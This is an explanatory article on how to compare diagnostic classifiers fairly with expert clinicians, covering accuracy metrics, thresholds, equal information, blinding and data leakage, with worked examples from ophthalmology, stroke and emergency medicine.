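# Comparing a Diagnostic Classifier with an Expert Clinician: Fair Design and What the Errors Show

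## What a head-to-head comparison measures

A diagnostic classifier is a computer model that takes patient data, such as a chest X-ray, a stained tissue slice or blood test results, and returns a score for how likely a disease is. Many of the tasks researchers build classifiers for are already the work of specialists, especially radiologists, who interpret scans, and pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope. The obvious test is to give the model and the specialists the same cases and count which is right more often.

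Many published comparisons do not test the model and the clinicians on the same new patients. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019) reviewed 82 studies that used deep learning, a method based on many-layered neural networks, to diagnose disease from medical images. Of these, 25 tested the model on patients from outside the data used to build it, and only 14 of those 25 had health professionals judge the same patients.

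### From patient data to a diagnosis

Most diagnostic classifiers learn from labelled examples. *The Clinician's Guide to the Machine Learning Galaxy* (Shen, Kann and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of lung cancer screening, where developers need thousands of CT scans on which experts have marked each nodule, a small spot in the lung, and labelled it benign or malignant. In each of many rounds of training, the model scores the examples, a formula called the loss function measures how far the scores are from the labels, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, to reduce the loss. *Machine learning in precision diabetes care and cardiovascular risk prediction* explains that developers typically check the model during training on a validation set, a group of cases not used to adjust the parameters.

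A model with millions of parameters can overfit, meaning it learns quirks of its training cases that don't apply to other patients. A convincing test therefore uses patients from another place or a later period. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) call this "external validation" in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, and use "internal validation" for tests on patients from the same population as the training data.

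To turn a score into a diagnosis, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which a patient counts as diseased. Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The common recommendation is to plan the more extensive cancer operation when that probability is 10% or higher. The threshold is deliberately low because undertreating a cancer is considered far more harmful than an unnecessary operation. A surgeon who follows it accepts up to nine such operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour.

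### What the doctors do, and who holds the answers

In a reader study, several clinicians, called readers, judge the same set of cases without knowing the true diagnoses. Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014) used data from a typical reader study in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. Ten radiologists each read CT scans of the colon from the same 107 patients, looking for polyps, the growths from which colon cancer develops. Each radiologist read the scans in a random order, marked any polyps, classified each patient as normal or abnormal, and gave each suspected polyp a confidence score from 1 to 100. They read every patient's scans twice, once with software that points out possible polyps and once without, two months apart so that memory would not help.

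Their study therefore compared radiologists with and without an aid, rather than a model with radiologists. Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026) separate these two designs in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*. Standalone comparisons, which include head-to-head ones, provide evidence on whether software could replace part of the human reading, while assisted comparisons provide evidence on whether it makes the human reader better. Of the 21 studies in their review, 11 were standalone, six were assisted and four did both.

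Either design needs a reference standard, which *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, defines as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. The guideline reserves "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors. A biopsy, a genetic test, a period of follow-up or a panel of experts can all serve as the reference standard. In the polyp study, it came from a panel of three experienced radiologists, two of whom had to agree, and who had the report of each patient's colonoscopy (an examination of the colon by camera). They judged that 60 of the 107 patients had polyps. When experts set the reference standard, they are commonly kept separate from the readers being tested, as *G4 & the balanced metric family* describes. A comparison counts an answer as right only if it agrees with the reference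 standard, so the way researchers set that standard can determine whether the classifier or the clinician scores higher.

### One thousand patients

Suppose that 1,000 patients come to a clinic with a suspicious symptom and that 100 of them have the disease. (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.) The share with the disease, here 10%, is the prevalence. A classifier with its threshold at a score of 0.3 labels 170 patients diseased, and 80 of those 170 really are. Sorting everyone by true diagnosis and given diagnosis produces a confusion matrix:

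| | Labelled diseased | Labelled healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly diseased | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly healthy | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all patients labeled correctly, which is 89% here (80 plus 810 out of 1,000). Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the classifier identifies, which is 80% (80 of 100). Specificity is the share of healthy patients it labels healthy, which is 90% (810 of 900). Positive predictive value is the share of positive calls that are right, which is 47% (80 of 170).

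People are often surprised that a patient with a positive result from this fairly good classifier is slightly more likely to be healthy than ill. This happens because healthy patients outnumber diseased ones nine to one, so the tenth of healthy patients who test positive form a bigger group than the four fifths of diseased patients who do. Van Calster and colleagues regard the predictive value as more clinically relevant than sensitivity and specificity. It starts from the result, which the doctor and patient have, rather than from the true diagnosis, which nobody knows yet.

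Accuracy is a poor guide when a disease is uncommon. A rule that labeled all 1,000 patients healthy would be correct for 900 of them. Its 90% accuracy would be higher than the classifier's, even though it would miss every case. Shen and colleagues make the same point with a model that predicts that nobody will win the lottery.

Now let two doctors judge the same 1,000 patients.

| | Diseased found | Diseased missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive calls that are right |
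|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 40 | 60 | 30 | 91% | 40% | 97% | 57% |
| Reader B | 70 | 30 | 60 | 91% | 70% | 93% | 54% |
| Classifier | 80 | 20 | 90 | 89% | 80% | 90% | 47% |

Reader A misses 60 diseased patients and raises 30 false alarms, while Reader B misses 30 and raises 60. Each makes 90 errors, so a study that reported only accuracy would rate them equal. It would also rank both above the classifier, even though Reader A misses three times as many diseased patients as the classifier does. Reader A may be more reluctant to diagnose disease, worse at detecting it, or both. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of reluctance and detection ability.

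The ranking also depends on prevalence. Test sets often contain a much higher proportion of disease than a clinic would see, so that readers don't have to go through many normal cases to find a few abnormal ones. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* reports a study in Singapore in which 17 radiologists read 500 cases, half of them malignant. If 500 of the invented 1,000 patients had the disease, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, accuracy would be 85% for the classifier, 82% for Reader B and 68% for Reader A, reversing the earlier order. The classifier's positive calls would be right 89% of the time, up from 47%.

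Even sensitivity and specificity would probably vary between settings. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that neither is a fixed property of a test, since both depend on how patients present and which tests they have already had.

### Moving the threshold

The classifier's 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity depend on the threshold its developers chose. At a threshold of 0.7, the same model might detect only 50 of the 100 diseased patients but raise just 18 false alarms. At 0.1, it might detect 95 but raise 270 false alarms. Accuracy would be 93% at the higher threshold and 72.5% at the lower one.

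Each pair of sensitivity and specificity is an operating point, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve joins all the operating points that a classifier can reach. The vertical axis shows sensitivity, and the horizontal axis shows one minus specificity, which is the share of healthy patients who get a false alarm. The invented classifier's curve climbs from the bottom left corner through 50% sensitivity at 2% false alarms, 80% at 10% and 95% at 30%, and ends in the top right corner, where it labels every patient diseased. An uninformative test follows the diagonal between those corners, and a perfect one runs up the left edge and along the top. A reader who answers only yes or no appears as a single point on the plot.

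The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, reduces the curve to one number, from 0.5 for an uninformative test to 1 for perfect separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Straight lines between the invented classifier's points give an AUC of about 0.91. The 100 diseased and 900 healthy patients form 90,000 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, and the classifier ranks about 91% of them correctly.

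ADNEX has the same AUC. Van Calster and colleagues tested it on 894 women. At the 10% threshold, it flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones, for a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 64% and an accuracy of 79%. Sensitivity is much higher than specificity because the threshold is low, and the AUC does not show this. The researchers point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold. They conclude that no AUC is high enough to establish that a model is useful.

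### Reading a test and deciding for a patient

Comparisons easily confuse two questions. The first is whether the classifier or the clinician reads the test better, meaning whose verdict on a given scan agrees more often with the reference standard. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC measure this. The second concerns usefulness, or whose decision would serve the patient better. A doctor in a clinic seldom has to decide from one image alone. The doctor also has the patient's history, an examination and perhaps last year's scan, and can order another test or wait three months. The better decision also depends on the patient's preferences, since some may dread surgery more than the disease, on the harm each error would do, and on whether treatment helps at all.

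Readers A and B are both 91% accurate, but replacing A with B finds 30 more diseased patients and gives 30 more healthy ones a false alarm. If the disease is a fast-growing but curable cancer, and an alarm means one extra scan, B serves these patients far better. If it is a slow-growing tumour that would rarely have caused trouble, and an alarm leads to an operation, A may do less harm.

In 1991, Fryback and Thornbury published a scale for radiology that ranks the evidence for an imaging technique on six levels. Diagnostic accuracy is level 2. Levels 3 to 6 cover the effect on the doctor's diagnosis, the effect on treatment, the patient's health, and the costs and benefits to society. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, applied an adapted version to research on 173 AI products certified for the European market. Of the 421 papers they added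 to an earlier survey, 57% addressed accuracy and about 24% addressed any higher level. Their search ended in March 2023. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues searched in April 2026, and none of their 21 studies assessed patient outcomes.

Opinions differ on how much the lower levels reveal about the higher ones. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* holds that success at each level is necessary but not sufficient for success at the next. *Systematic review of the effects of care*, which covers clinical prediction rules (formulas that combine a patient's signs and test results), holds that better accuracy neither guarantees better health nor is required for it. The second view seems safer for classifiers, because a model no more accurate than a specialist could still help patients if it returned a result the same day in a hospital that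 has no specialist.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model that guides treatment can also do harm while its performance figures look good. They call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. Roughly, the model predicts that certain patients will do badly, so doctors withhold a treatment that would have helped them. The patients then do badly, and the prediction counts as correct.

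Whichever question a study asks, the answer depends on choices that researchers make before anyone reads a case. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, who write about contests between people and algorithms in general, want a test that favours neither side, matched trials for both, and a proper account of who the human participants were. For a classifier and a group of clinicians, the choices include:

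- what information each side receives;
- whether anyone judging the cases could know the outcome;
- who settles the reference standard, and by what method;
- which clinicians take part, and how much time they have;
- where the threshold lies, and whether the researchers fixed it in advance;
- how many of the test patients are ill, and how severely;
- how heavily a miss counts against a false alarm.

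Researchers also have to decide whether to report results patient by patient. If a classifier and a clinician each miss 20 patients, they may be missing the same 20 or 40 different ones.

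## Giving both sides the same information

Researchers often report that the classifier and the clinicians had the same inputs. "The same inputs" can mean several things, and a study may meet one definition but not another.

### What "the same inputs" can mean

At a minimum, both sides judge the same cases. A stricter study also gives them the same information about each patient. If the classifier gets a scan plus the patient's age and sex, the clinicians get only those items.

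The classifier and the clinician can receive the same variables in different forms. Many classifiers work from a long list of numbers that software extracts from a scan, such as the average brightness of a region or the coarseness of its texture. A radiologist could do little with such a list and has to look at the image. The difference can favour either side, because the software may pick up contrasts too slight for the eye but discard a shape that a specialist would recognise.

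Background knowledge can differ too. A classifier trained on patients from the test hospital reflects how common each disease is among them and how earlier cases turned out. A reader from ordinary practice may expect one patient in a hundred to have the disease when half the test patients do. Researchers can narrow this gap by telling readers the proportion of diseased patients in the test, or by letting them practise on cases with known answers.

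### Clinical versus statistical prediction

Psychologists were debating equal information decades before deep learning. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl examined whether experts or formulas make better predictions about people, and he separated the data from the method of combining them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines two such methods. In the clinical method, a person considers the data informally, perhaps with colleagues, while in the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the data into an answer. Either method can use an interviewer's impression, as long as someone records it as a rating.

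Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one counts. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better. In some of these studies, the expert had far more information than the formula used. Theodore Sarbin (1943) compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted students' grades from their high school rank and an aptitude test score. The counsellors had both of these, plus further test results and an interview with each student, but they did no better than the equation.

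*Diagnosticians vs. diagnostic signs* (Goldberg, 1965) compared clinicians with a simple rule that used the same test scores. The scores came from 861 psychiatric patients on 11 scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-or-false questionnaire. From the scores alone, 29 clinical psychologists and trainees judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic, with the hospital's diagnosis as the reference standard. The clinicians were right 62% of the time on average, and the best of them reached 67%. The rule was right 70% of the time. It adds three of the scores, subtracts two others and calls the patient psychotic if the total is 45 or more.

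Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used the same judgements to build a formula for each clinician that predicted that clinician's own verdicts from the 11 scores. These formulas agreed with the true diagnosis slightly better than the clinicians did, with an average correlation of 0.31 against 0.28. A clinician who sees the same profile on two days may answer differently, while a formula always applies the same weights.

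*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) drew 92 comparisons from 67 studies of mental health predictions and also found a modest advantage for statistical methods.

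Clinicians sometimes outperform a formula when they have more information than it does. Grove and Meehl found nothing in common among the eight studies that clearly favoured clinicians, and attributed these results to chance and to the clinicians having received more data than the formula. But extra information can also hurt. In the 2000 analysis, clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the data included an interview. Much of this literature suggests that people are good at collecting information but less good at weighing many pieces of it together.

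That lesson applies only partly to medical images. Goldberg's clinicians received 11 measurements, and their only job was to combine them. A radiologist also has to find the nodule and judge its edges, so an image classifier that outperforms a radiologist may be better at detecting and judging such features, at combining them, or at both.

### Limiting clinicians to the model's inputs

Goldberg's design, which gives the clinician exactly the information the model gets, is still common. Its advantage is that any difference in results must come from how each side used that information. It also takes little extra work, since researchers can reuse the files on which they tested the model.

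A recent example is about nonarteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy (NAION), a sudden loss of sight in which the optic nerve loses part of its blood supply. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Application of a multimodal model integrating optical coherence tomography angiography (OCTA)*, trained a small neural network on eye scans that map blood flow and on facts such as age, sex, diabetes and smoking. Its first task was to tell the unaffected eye of a patient with NAION in one eye from a healthy person's eye, as a stand-in for spotting people at risk. Its second was to tell acute NAION from acute optic neuritis, an inflammation of the nerve that can look much the same.

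Two specialists in optic nerve disease, with 10 and 25 years of experience, did both tasks without knowing the diagnoses. They received "exactly the same input information as the model", meaning the full set of scans plus age, sex and relevant medical history.

| Task | Judge | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye at risk or healthy eye | Specialist, 10 years | 61% | 82% | 41% |
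| | Specialist, 25 years | 74% | 78% | 70% |
| | Model | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| NAION or optic neuritis | Specialist, 10 years | 72% | 69% | 71% |
| | Specialist, 25 years | 79% | 87% | 57% |
| | Model | 94% | 96% | 93% |

The specialists and the network had the same variables, but the specialists looked at the scans, while the network received numbers that software had computed from them. They also differed in background knowledge. The clinical data listed snoring for about 80% of the at-risk eyes and 38% of the healthy ones. The network could learn from labelled cases how much weight to give that difference, while a specialist who knew that sleep apnoea is a risk factor would still have had to guess. Adding clinical data to the measurements from one layer of the retina improved the model considerably, raising its AUC on this task from 0.84 to 0.94.

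The two sides do not even appear to have judged the same set of eyes. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of diseased and healthy cases, so those shares can be calculated from the three figures. On the first task, the specialists' results imply that half the eyes were at risk, while the model's imply about 59%. On the second, the senior specialist's results imply that nearly three quarters of the eyes had NAION, while the model's imply fewer than half. The other specialist's accuracy is higher than both the sensitivity and the specificity, which is impossible. Still, the gap between the model and the specialists on the first task is too wide for a different mix of cases alone to explain.

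The specialists also had to work without their best evidence. Yang and colleagues note that clinicians routinely separate the two diseases by asking whether it hurts to move the eye and by checking how the pupils react to light. The hospital's own criteria for diagnosing optic neuritis included pain and abnormal pupils. The first task is even less like clinical practice, because a patient in a clinic would mention having lost sight in the other eye. The study therefore supports a claim about reading these scans alongside a short history, but it is much weaker evidence about diagnosing patients. Yang and colleagues themselves present the model as an aid to clinical evaluation.

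Restricting clinicians can also hurt their performance by making them work in an unfamiliar way. A pathologist who normally examines several slides and orders extra stains may do badly when limited to one slide, as pathologists were in a study of Spitz tumours (skin growths that can resemble melanoma). The lower score then partly reflects the restriction.

### Giving clinicians everything they would normally have

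The alternative is to let clinicians work as usual, whatever data the model receives. Lee argues for this in *Is Artificial Intelligence Better Than Human Clinicians in Predicting Patient Outcomes?* A model can use only recorded data, whereas a clinician meets the patient and notices things that rarely reach the record. Nurses' and doctors' notes capture some of these things, but inconsistently. Lee discusses predicting future events, such as death or hospital readmission, but the argument applies equally to diagnosis.

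*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) compared a model with the decisions radiologists had made in routine screening in Britain and the United States. Six radiologists also read 500 of the American cases afresh. Unlike the model, the radiologists had each woman's history and her earlier mammograms, which show whether a suspicious area is new or has grown. The model still had a lower false alarm rate than the original readers, by 5.7 percentage points in the United States and 1.2 in Britain, and a lower miss rate, by 9.4 and 2.7 points respectively. In the separate reading, its AUC was 11.5 percentage points higher than the average of the six radiologists.

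Unequal information can't easily explain a result like this, because the model won with less information than the radiologists had. If the radiologists had won, the study would have been much harder to interpret, because they might have been more skilled or might simply have had last year's mammogram. A design that gives clinicians all the available information is therefore most informative when the model wins. If the model does poorly, the result doesn't show whether its developers should improve the training or add the missing data.

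A statistical test can sometimes show whether the clinician's extra information matters. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, 2023) describes one that pairs patients whose recorded data are the same or nearly so, then swaps the expert's judgements within each pair at random, many times over. If the expert relied only on the recorded data, the swapped judgements should be about as accurate as the real ones. If the real ones are consistently better, the expert must be using information missing from the data. Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the gut. The doctors did appear to use information that a standard risk score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate overall. A clinician can have useful extra information and still be less accurate than a classifier because they combine all their information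 badly.

The same uncertainty affects studies that treat disagreement with a model as a doctor's mistake. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer presents work with Sendhil Mullainathan on which emergency patients should be tested for a blocked heart artery. The algorithm has the patient's record up to triage, the first quick assessment on arrival, but not the physical examination. A doctor who leaves a "high-risk" patient untested may have made an error, or may have found something reassuring on examination. To tell these apart, Mullainathan and Obermeyer followed the untested patients. Those the model rated high-risk later had heart attacks and other serious events at high rates, which is hard to explain if their doctors had found good reason not to test them.

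### Testing clinicians both ways

In a third design, the same clinicians judge the same cases twice, once with only the model's inputs and once with more information. The difference between their two scores measures how much the extra information helps them, and the model can be compared with the clinicians under both conditions. The retinal referral study described in a later section did this by testing experts with and without the patients' notes.

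Reading each case twice takes longer, and readers may remember cases from the first reading. Researchers can leave a long gap between readings, like the two months in Mallett and colleagues' polyp study. They can also have readers record a first answer from the scan and then open the rest of the file. The second method is quicker, but readers who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

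*OCT-based optic neuropathy diagnosis using explainable and privacy-preserving machine learning* (Hasan, Phu and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this design with a different eye scan, which measures the thickness of the layers at the back of the eye. The first question was whether an eye was normal or showed damage of the kind that follows loss of nerve cells. For damaged eyes, the second question was whether the cause was glaucoma or something else, such as poor blood supply to the nerve, dementia or Parkinson's disease. Three clinicians with 6 to 12 years of experience graded both unmasked scans and masked versions, which showed only the thickness values and maps of how the eye departed from normal.

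On the masked scans, the clinicians averaged 60% accuracy on the first question and 63% on the second, while the best models reached 86% and 87%. Unmasking the data made little difference on the first question and helped slightly on the second, and the clinicians stayed well behind the models on both. If the masking had caused the gap, removing it should have narrowed the gap more.

Even the full scan gives these clinicians far less information than they normally have. Hasan and colleagues withheld age, medical history and earlier results from the masked readings to match the model. The match was not exact, since one of the model's 82 inputs was the patient's age or sex. The clinic had diagnosed glaucoma using the patient's history, eye pressure, a visual field test and an examination of the nerve, and had identified dementia and Parkinson's disease from what patients reported and the medicines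 they took. Those two conditions account for 116 of the 477 eyes in the damaged group, so the first question partly asked eye clinicians to detect brain disease from a retinal scan, which they do not ordinarily do. A second reading with the whole patient file would have been more revealing.

Varying the amount of information can change the result. Brodeur and colleagues gave a large language model and two physicians the same emergency patients' records at successive stages of care. According to allenlimd's summary in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the model scored 67% at triage against 50% to 55% for the physicians, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at admission, when the full workup was available. The model may perform better than physicians when information is limited. *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*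 offers another explanation, that the two physicians were specialists in internal medicine, who normally take over at admission and do not do triage. With only two physicians, the study cannot separate these explanations, but testing at triage alone would not have revealed the change that needs explaining.

### When the clinician's judgement is already in the data

Even when a classifier and a clinician receive the same inputs, many of those inputs record what a clinician thought as well as facts about the patient. A doctor who orders a blood test for heart damage already suspects a heart problem, and a classifier trained on hospital records can use the order as a clue whatever the result. *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 laboratory tests. For 233 of them, whether a doctor had ordered the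 test was associated with the patient's chance of surviving three years. The timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did in 68% of the tests for which the two could be compared.

According to *Behind the paper*, *Machine Learning for Patient Risk Stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) set out to test whether clinical models go beyond what clinicians already suspect. The researchers trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using only basic facts about the patient and records of what staff did, such as the charges for the first day's tests and treatments. The models had no test results or vital signs. They predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, close to published models that used the full record. Much of a full-record model's score may therefore come from the decisions of the doctors it is compared with. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues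 suggest using a model of clinicians' actions as the baseline that a new model must beat before anyone concludes that it adds to what clinicians already suspect.

Images contain such traces too. Dermatologists often draw on the skin beside a mole they find worrying, and the ink appears in the photograph. Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a melanoma classifier on 130 skin growths, with and without surgical ink. The ink raised the classifier's melanoma scores, and its specificity fell from 84% to 46%. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, and the tube shows up on later X-rays. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging*, found that a classifier for collapsed lung had an AUC of 0.94 when the diseased patients had a chest tube but 0.77 when they did not, although the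 patients without a tube are the ones whose disease might still be unnoticed.

A radiologist in a reader study would also see a treatment tube in an image, so even when both sides have identical inputs, the test partly measures how well they spot treatment. Researchers can crop out ink and labels, report results separately for untreated patients, and use only data that existed when the clinician first had to decide. The last step is harder with hospital records because staff often enter information hours after the event.

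### Feedback from past cases

The psychologist Gary Klein, who studies how experts make decisions, has objected that models learn from outcomes while physicians get no such feedback. On this view, the comparison is unequal even when both sides receive the same information, because the model has trained on thousands of cases with known answers and the physician may never have learned how most past patients turned out.

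*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which Klein wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, explains why this could matter. It argues that expert intuition deserves trust when the situation has regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. It cites an estimate that chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. Chess players soon find out whether a move was bad, but emergency doctors often send a patient home or to a ward and hear nothing more. Michigan Medicine's *How AI is helping emergency physicians learn from their patients* describes a tool called "Tell Me What Happens Next", built to give doctors this missing feedback.

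How much the objection matters depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. A hospital choosing between a classifier and its present staff needs to know which is more accurate now, and the reason the staff had less practice makes no difference to the patient. But the lack of feedback is a serious gap in the evidence for the claim that human judgement cannot match a model on a certain task. Better feedback might also be a cheaper way to improve accuracy than the software.

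Goldberg's diagnostic task, described in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989), is a rare direct test of whether feedback lets clinicians match a simple rule. Researchers gave judges 300 further MMPI profiles with the correct diagnosis on the back of each, so that they learned immediately whether they were right. After 4,000 practice judgements, none had matched the rule's 70%. However, the 11 scores are only loosely related to the diagnosis, and by Kahneman and Klein's account practice helps little when there are few reliable patterns to learn. Scans and tissue slides contain far more structure, so the result may not hold for them.

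Neither eye study describes giving the clinicians practice cases with answers before the test. Doing so would be fairly easy, since the developers already have a labelled training set. A few hundred cases would show them how common each disease is in the test population and what it looks like on that scanner, though this would not equal the model's training. If the clinicians' scores rose sharply, part of the model's lead would have come from familiarity with the data.

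## Hiding the outcome

A test of diagnostic skill means little if either side can get the answers some other way. Blinding, or masking, protects against this for clinicians by withholding anything that would reveal a patient's diagnosis. A model can get the answers through data leakage, in which information about the test cases gets into its training. Leakage is harder to notice because a classifier just returns a high score, whereas a doctor can report remembering a patient.

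### What the clinicians must not know

Knowing the final diagnosis changes what people find in a scan. A radiologist who has heard that a patient turned out to have cancer may search the image until something looks suspicious. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, call this information bias and warn that it distorts results more when a test depends on someone's judgement. In a study of bladder tumours that they give as an example of good practice, two radiologists read CT images of each patient's bladder before the reference standard, a cystoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bladder with a camera. The radiologists therefore could not have known the cystoscopy result when they made their judgements.

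Most reader studies use old cases with the outcome already on file, so researchers have to remove the diagnosis from reports, labels and file names. Many don't report whether they did. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, which reviewed 18 studies of a blood test for serious infection in newborn babies, found information about masking in only two.

Whoever reads the reference standard also has to be blinded to the test result. Pavlou and colleagues point out that a reader who knows the test was positive may search harder for disease. An expert panel that could see the classifier's scores would have the same problem.

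Later tests can also reveal the diagnosis. Suppose a neurologist is judging a recording of eye movements from the day a dizzy patient arrived at hospital. If the file also contains an MRI scan from two days later, the neurologist will probably rely on the MRI. For other patients, an appointment at a cancer clinic is nearly as revealing. The usual safeguard is to choose a cutoff time in the patient's care and remove everything staff added to the file after it.

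Readers can also exploit the study's mix of cases. In the polyp study described earlier, 60 of the 107 patients had polyps. A radiologist who knew that number could mark 60 patients as abnormal and then call the rest normal without looking. Researchers therefore shuffle the cases, withhold the exact count and give no feedback during the test. They can still tell readers roughly how common the disease is.

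Finally, a clinician may recognise a patient. *Separation of stroke from vestibular neuritis using the video head impulse test* (Wang, Sreerama and colleagues, 2025) compared models with four experts on patients from two Sydney hospitals. *Separating stroke and acute unilateral vestibulopathy using history, examination and vestibular tests* (Wang, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of five clinicians examined such patients at one of these hospitals, Royal Prince Alfred, during the same years. Three of the four experts belonged to that group, so they had probably examined many of the patients whose test results they later judged "blind". The researchers avoided this problem in the key comparison by using patients from the other hospital, where none of the experts worked. Without a second hospital, researchers can wait a long time before showing clinicians the test results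 and ask them to report any case they recognise.

### What the training data must not contain

The simplest leak is a test patient whose data are also in the training set. This can happen even when no image appears twice. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* describes a neural network trained to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The researchers cut each person's recording into short segments and divided the segments at random, so most people had segments in both the training and test sets. The network's accuracy on the test segments was 99.8%. It could have reached that score by learning what each person's recording looked like, without learning anything general about Alzheimer's disease.

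Popular public datasets have the same flaw. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* reports that one version of a well-known collection of retinal scans had a 92% overlap between its training and test sets, and that performance was lower on a later version with none. *MalariaNet* describes a set of 27,558 blood cell images from the slides of only about 200 patients. Every file name includes the slide's identifier, yet researchers have usually split the images cell by cell.

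The safeguard is to split the data by patient. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers appendicitis in children, recommends keeping all of a child's records together, including repeat admissions and serial blood samples. Researchers also need to split the data before preparing it. If they first create artificial cases to balance the two groups, or use everyone's data to choose the most useful variables, information from the test patients reaches the training set.

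A subtler leak comes from variables that staff recorded after the diagnosis, or because of it. Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to tell a stroke from an inflamed balance nerve using up to 203 items from each patient's history, examination and tests. Some patients had the balance tests, for research purposes, after a brain scan had already shown a stroke, so the tester could have known the diagnosis. The researchers mention that the physical examination record also partly reflects a clinician's suspicion, because an expert who doesn't find the typical signs of an inflamed nerve may look more carefully for weakness or unsteadiness, which point to a stroke.

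A missing test can hint at the diagnosis, just as an ordered one can. In the same study, staff did not give the main balance test to patients whose scans had shown a tear in an artery, which can cause a stroke. The researchers left missing values blank and used algorithms that can learn from blanks, so a model could have learned that a missing result suggests a stroke. This affected few patients (four strokes lacked the bedside version of the test for this reason). Developers can guard against such leaks by checking when staff entered each variable and testing whether the pattern of blanks alone predicts the diagnosis.

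### Published cases and language models

Large language models learn from so much text that they may have already seen a test case and its answer, a problem image classifiers rarely face. Medical journals publish difficult cases together with their solutions, and researchers like to use these cases as tests. The *New England Journal of Medicine* has published case discussions from Massachusetts General Hospital for about a century, and other articles and websites repeat many of them. A model trained on a case may return the published diagnosis without working it out from the findings. Splitting by patient doesn't help, because the people running the test usually don't know what was in the training text.

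The usual safeguard is to test the model on cases published after its training data ended, or on unpublished hospital records. Microsoft's researchers, for example, kept the newest journal cases for the final test of their diagnostic system. The model also must not have internet access, because it could look up the case. Doctors in the comparison need the same restriction, though some may have read the case when it was published.

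Brodeur and colleagues, who ran the emergency department study in the previous section, checked how much this leak mattered. The model they tested included the correct diagnosis among its suggestions for 80% of journal cases published before its training data ended and 74% of those published afterwards. Chance could easily explain the difference. This suggests that memory does not explain most of the model's success, although there were too few newer cases to rule out a modest effect.

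### Stroke or vestibular neuritis

Wang and colleagues took more care over blinding in their 2025 study than many comparisons do, and they published enough detail for readers to check the result. The study examined sudden, severe, persistent vertigo, which usually has one of two causes. Vestibular neuritis, inflammation of the nerve that carries balance signals from the inner ear, is unpleasant but gets better by itself. A stroke at the back of the brain can be fatal and may need urgent treatment to restore blood flow. Emergency doctors can't rely on obvious signs of stroke, such as slurred speech or a weak arm, because these may be absent in two-thirds of stroke patients with this kind of vertigo.

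The head impulse test helps to tell neuritis from stroke. An examiner turns the patient's head quickly while the patient looks at a fixed point. Normally a reflex moves the eyes the opposite way to keep them on the target. In neuritis the reflex is weak on one side, so the eyes move with the head and then jump back in a "catch-up saccade". Many stroke patients have a normal reflex, so a normal result is more worrying than an abnormal one. In the video version, goggles record the movements of the head and eyes, and software calculates the gain for each of the six semicircular canals, the inner-ear sensors of rotation. The gain is roughly the eye speed divided by the head speed.

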